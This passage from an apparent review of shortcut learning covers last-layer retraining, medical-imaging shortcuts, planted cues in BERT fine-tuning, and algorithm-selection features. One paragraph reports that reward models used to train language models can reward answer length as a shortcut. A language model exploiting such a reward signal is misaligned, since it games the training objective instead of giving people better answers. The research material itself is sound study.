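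Retraining also leaves some of the reliance in place. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on Dominoes by replacing one half of an image with the same half of another image and recording how much the network's output changed. Their score is the average of

effect of the core half / (effect of the core half + effect of the spurious half).

A network trained without the spurious correlation scored 95.6%, and an ordinary network scored 69.9%. Retraining the ordinary network's last layer raised its score to 81.6%, closing a little under half of the gap.

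Chew and Wang attribute the remaining reliance to a layer that averages each internal map over the whole image. The digit and the vehicle activate the same map in different places, but averaging combines them into one number, so no choice of weights in the last layer can fully separate them. They replaced the average with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each part of an image, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data. This raised the score to 95.2%. On Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the module did no better than retraining the last layer alone.

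In this study, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images only from 67.4% to 73.3%, much less than the gain to 92.9% in the earlier experiment. Chew and Wang used a smaller network that started from random weights, so it had probably learned less about birds. The studies also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that reweighting features works well only when the network has already learned the core features well.

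Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They also concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Medical images

In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system and about 1% from the other showed pneumonia. On new images from both systems, the model had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time. But ranking patients by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. At a third hospital system, the model's AUC fell to 0.82.

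The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from metal tokens visible in the images. Their drop in performance at the third hospital suggests that they also used this information in their predictions, although patients there may have been harder to diagnose. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays also relied on clues outside the lungs, such as text markers, and were much less accurate at new hospitals.

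Researchers have since found many such clues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the scanner's manufacturer in brain scans, surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin, and chest drains in X-rays. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds differences in image resolution and in hospitals' workflows. Workflow differences made the portable scanner in the earlier example informative.

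High accuracy can be misleading when a model relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the drain is an effect of the diagnosis. The model will do well on patients who are already being treated but may miss undiagnosed patients, for whom it would be most useful.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) uses probes to find the depth at which such real shortcuts appear in MedCLIP, a model that links medical images to text. Earlier work with planted shortcuts found that noise spread across the whole image could be detected in early layers, but a small red square only in later ones. Knowing the depth may help researchers choose which layers to retrain, but a probe alone can't show that the diagnosis depends on the drain.

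*RoentMod* (2025) tests diagnostic models more directly by editing real X-rays with a generative model and observing how the predictions change. Its results indicate that leading models that predict several diseases at once may use shortcuts. One proposed reason is that diseases often occur together, so a model can use signs of one to predict another. Whether those signs are spurious features depends on the model's purpose. Using them may improve an estimate of a patient's overall risk, but it is a fault in a tool that should report what is visible in the image. The test assumes that the edits made no unintended changes that the models can detect.

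It is harder to tell whether a model relies on a spurious feature when the feature is age, sex or race. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) notes that networks can predict age and sex from photographs of the retina, and that chest X-ray models encode sex and race. The earlier audits that established this didn't test whether disease predictions use the information, or whether any such use reflects a shortcut or shared biology. For example, ageing changes the retina and also raises the risk of many diseases, so the same visible change can be a sign of both. The audit in *Shortcut or Overlap?* therefore compares patients of matched ages. The same ambiguity affects earlier work on Alzheimer's disease that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes. The brain regions a model used for diagnosis aligned with those that indicated sex or race, but the diagnosis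 may have relied on different information from the same regions.

### Language models

In a controlled experiment, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*) added strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" to customer reviews, so that the apparent source matched the sentiment 90% of the time in training. They fine-tuned BERT to predict the sentiment, then tested it on data with several different match rates. The table gives average F1 scores, which should be close to accuracy here because the labels are equally common.

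| Method | 90% match | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| New last layer on an unchanged BERT | 87.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 15.3 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |

The scores for ordinary fine-tuning fall almost on a straight line. If we treat them as accuracies, the line implies that the model correctly classifies 98% of reviews in which the string fits the sentiment and 31% of those in which it doesn't. When the two conflict, the model therefore usually predicts the sentiment that the string indicates, but the words of the review still have some influence. For the unchanged BERT with a new last layer, the figures are 97% and 6%.

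Causal fine-tuning keeps a copy of BERT from before fine-tuning and looks for what its representations share with those of the fine-tuned version, assuming that the planted link affects only the fine-tuned one. It separately summarises surface cues from the individual words. To make a prediction, it combines the shared part with surface cues from 20 other reviews in turn and averages the results, so the review's own string has less influence. When the researchers replaced the older copy with a second copy of the fine-tuned model, the benefit disappeared, as expected.

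Even with this method, the implied accuracy is only 44% when the string is misleading. It also isn't always the best method. In a second experiment, with a cue in common words such as "and" and "the", the score for ordinary fine-tuning on Amazon reviews fell from 92.4 to 49.3. At the reversed rate, causal fine-tuning scored 56.4 and weight averaging, a general method for smoothing training, scored 59.8. Causal fine-tuning scored slightly higher only when the researchers made the cue stronger.

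BERT can also rely on a natural property of a text, such as its sentiment. Veitch and colleagues labeled a product review as helpful if its votes from readers exceeded a threshold, and they linked helpfulness to sentiment by setting different thresholds for positive and negative reviews. They then varied the strength and direction of this link in the test data. Ordinary fine-tuned models became much less accurate, and they did worse than chance when the link differed most from the one in the training data. Training with a penalty suited to the causal structure of the data made accuracy more stable.

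Larger language models can learn less obvious cues. Yu, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Shaib and colleagues that post-trained language models learn syntactic shortcuts. A model may associate a sentence pattern with a subject area and respond to the pattern even when the words no longer fit that subject.

Reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer and are used to train language models further, can use length as a shortcut. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in three settings, most of the increase in reward during such training came from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement in quality ratings. Length is still relevant to quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful detail. A sharper test of whether a reward model relies on length itself would be to pad an answer with words that add no information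 and see whether the predicted reward rises.

### Predicting which algorithm will win

With tabular data, it is usually unclear which features a model should ignore. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found a task where this is known exactly. An optimisation algorithm searches for the input that gives a function its lowest value. Different algorithms suit different functions, so researchers train models to predict which algorithm will do best on a function from features calculated from a sample of its values.

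Some of these algorithms use only the order of a function's values, so they would search in the same way if the values 1, 2 and 3 became 1, 4 and 9. The Rubber Ruler Test therefore stretches the values of the test functions with random curves that preserve their order, runs the algorithms again, and checks whether the model still predicts the results.

Tanaka and colleagues applied it to two order-based algorithms, CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead, on 24 families of functions with ten inputs each. They trained a neural network on 2,400 functions to predict how often one algorithm beats the other, and tested it on 240 more from the same families. Stretching changed 23 of the 59 features but left the target identical for all 240 functions. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

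| Features | Original test functions | Stretched test functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, calculated from values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| The 36 that stretching can't change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 59, calculated from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Values and ranks together | About 0.85 | At most 0.25 |

This tests counterfactual invariance with a known right answer, because the prediction should not have changed for any function. The researchers had taken the usual precaution of rescaling every function's values to the same range before calculating the features, but it was not enough. Tree-based models gave similar results.

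In the last row, the network had all the rank-based features, which could have given it an R² of 0.66 on the stretched functions, but it still relied on features that failed. Adding good features to a table therefore doesn't stop a model from using bad ones.

The values probably helped on the original functions because the sampled features describe the order imperfectly, just as skipping breakfast seemed to predict disease when the survey recorded diet with errors. The values may also help a model identify which of the 24 families a function belongs to, as the X-ray networks identified the hospital. Tanaka and colleagues cite work showing that this kind of test split largely measures how well a model identifies the function.

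Adding stretched functions to the training data reduced the problem. The R² on stretched test functions rose to 0.58 with values alone and 0.69 with values and ranks together. But this requires knowing which changes should not affect the target. For two algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching changes the target too, and no remedy raised the R² on stretched functions above 0.16.

A model that passes the test may still fail on new kinds of function. When Tanaka and colleagues tested models on whole families left out of training, the median R² was negative in every condition. Their main result concerns one pair of algorithms, and the comparison between 0.23 and 0.45 was inconclusive once they allowed for chance in the choice of the 24 families. The drop from 0.85 on these functions is still direct evidence of reliance, since neither the target nor the other 36 features changed.

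### Planted and natural correlations

Much of the most precise evidence comes from correlations that researchers added to the data themselves. They pasted the birds in Waterbirds onto their backgrounds, stacked digits on vehicles for Dominoes and inserted the strings into the reviews. Because they added the cue, they know what a model should ignore. But they also chose how strong and how visible the cue is, so these experiments show that models can rely heavily on a shortcut, not how often they do in practice.

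*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* divides natural correlations into two kinds. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The second kind is more likely to disappear suddenly, because a new user of the model may collect data differently. The X-rays from two hospital systems are a naturally occurring example of this second kind. The spurious features in CelebA and MultiNLI also occurred naturally, and models trained in the ordinary way still did badly on the smallest groups.

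The size of the damage depends on how often natural shifts reverse a correlation, which none of these studies measures. In the experiment with source strings, ordinary fine-tuning lost 27 points when the match rate fell from 90% to 50%, where the string carries no information, and another 27 when it fell to 10%. About half of the drop from 91 to 38 therefore requires a reversal. At the third hospital system in the pneumonia study, where the clue to the hospital was of little use, the model became worse but remained well above chance. The random subsets of features that Nastl and Hardt tested also showed no sign of a reversal in their tabular tasks.

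### Do larger pretrained models rely on shortcuts less?

Pretraining can supply better core features, as the comparison between the two Waterbirds studies suggests, but it doesn't ensure that a model uses them. With only a new last layer trained on biased data, the pretrained BERT was almost always wrong when the source string was misleading. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data reduced its reliance on the string. Yu, Zhou and colleagues remark that pretrained models are robust to many small changes in their input, so planting an effective cue in text can take some effort. With enough training data, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as their causal method.

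Size may have the opposite effect. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks prefer available features more strongly, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites evidence that models with very many parameters can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. Larger models are usually also pretrained on more data, so comparing a small model with a large one mixes the two effects. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary size and pretraining data independently, fine-tune every model on the same biased examples, and then change only the spurious feature.

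### What mitigation costs

Mitigation lowers accuracy in the training domain by amounts that vary widely. Causal fine-tuning lost 0.8 points at the training match rate and gained 11.4 at the reversed one. Replacing values with ranks lowered the algorithm-selection model's R² by 0.19 on the original functions, and retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy by between 0.7 and 4.9 points on the four datasets above.

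Last-layer retraining can also fail to change a network's reliance on a feature by much. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. When an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, one network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the network's last layer on images without the original textures, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from the start on the altered images classified by shape 81.4% of the time and had 60.3% accuracy on ordinary images.

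Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how common the difficult cases will be. In CelebA, blond men make up 1% of the training images, and the worst-group accuracy of 46.9% before retraining is probably theirs. If so, retraining raised their accuracy by at least 41 points and lowered everyone else's by about 4.5 points on average. The retrained model would then be more accurate overall in a new domain if blond men made up more than about 10% of the people there, but the original model would be more accurate if they stayed at 1%.
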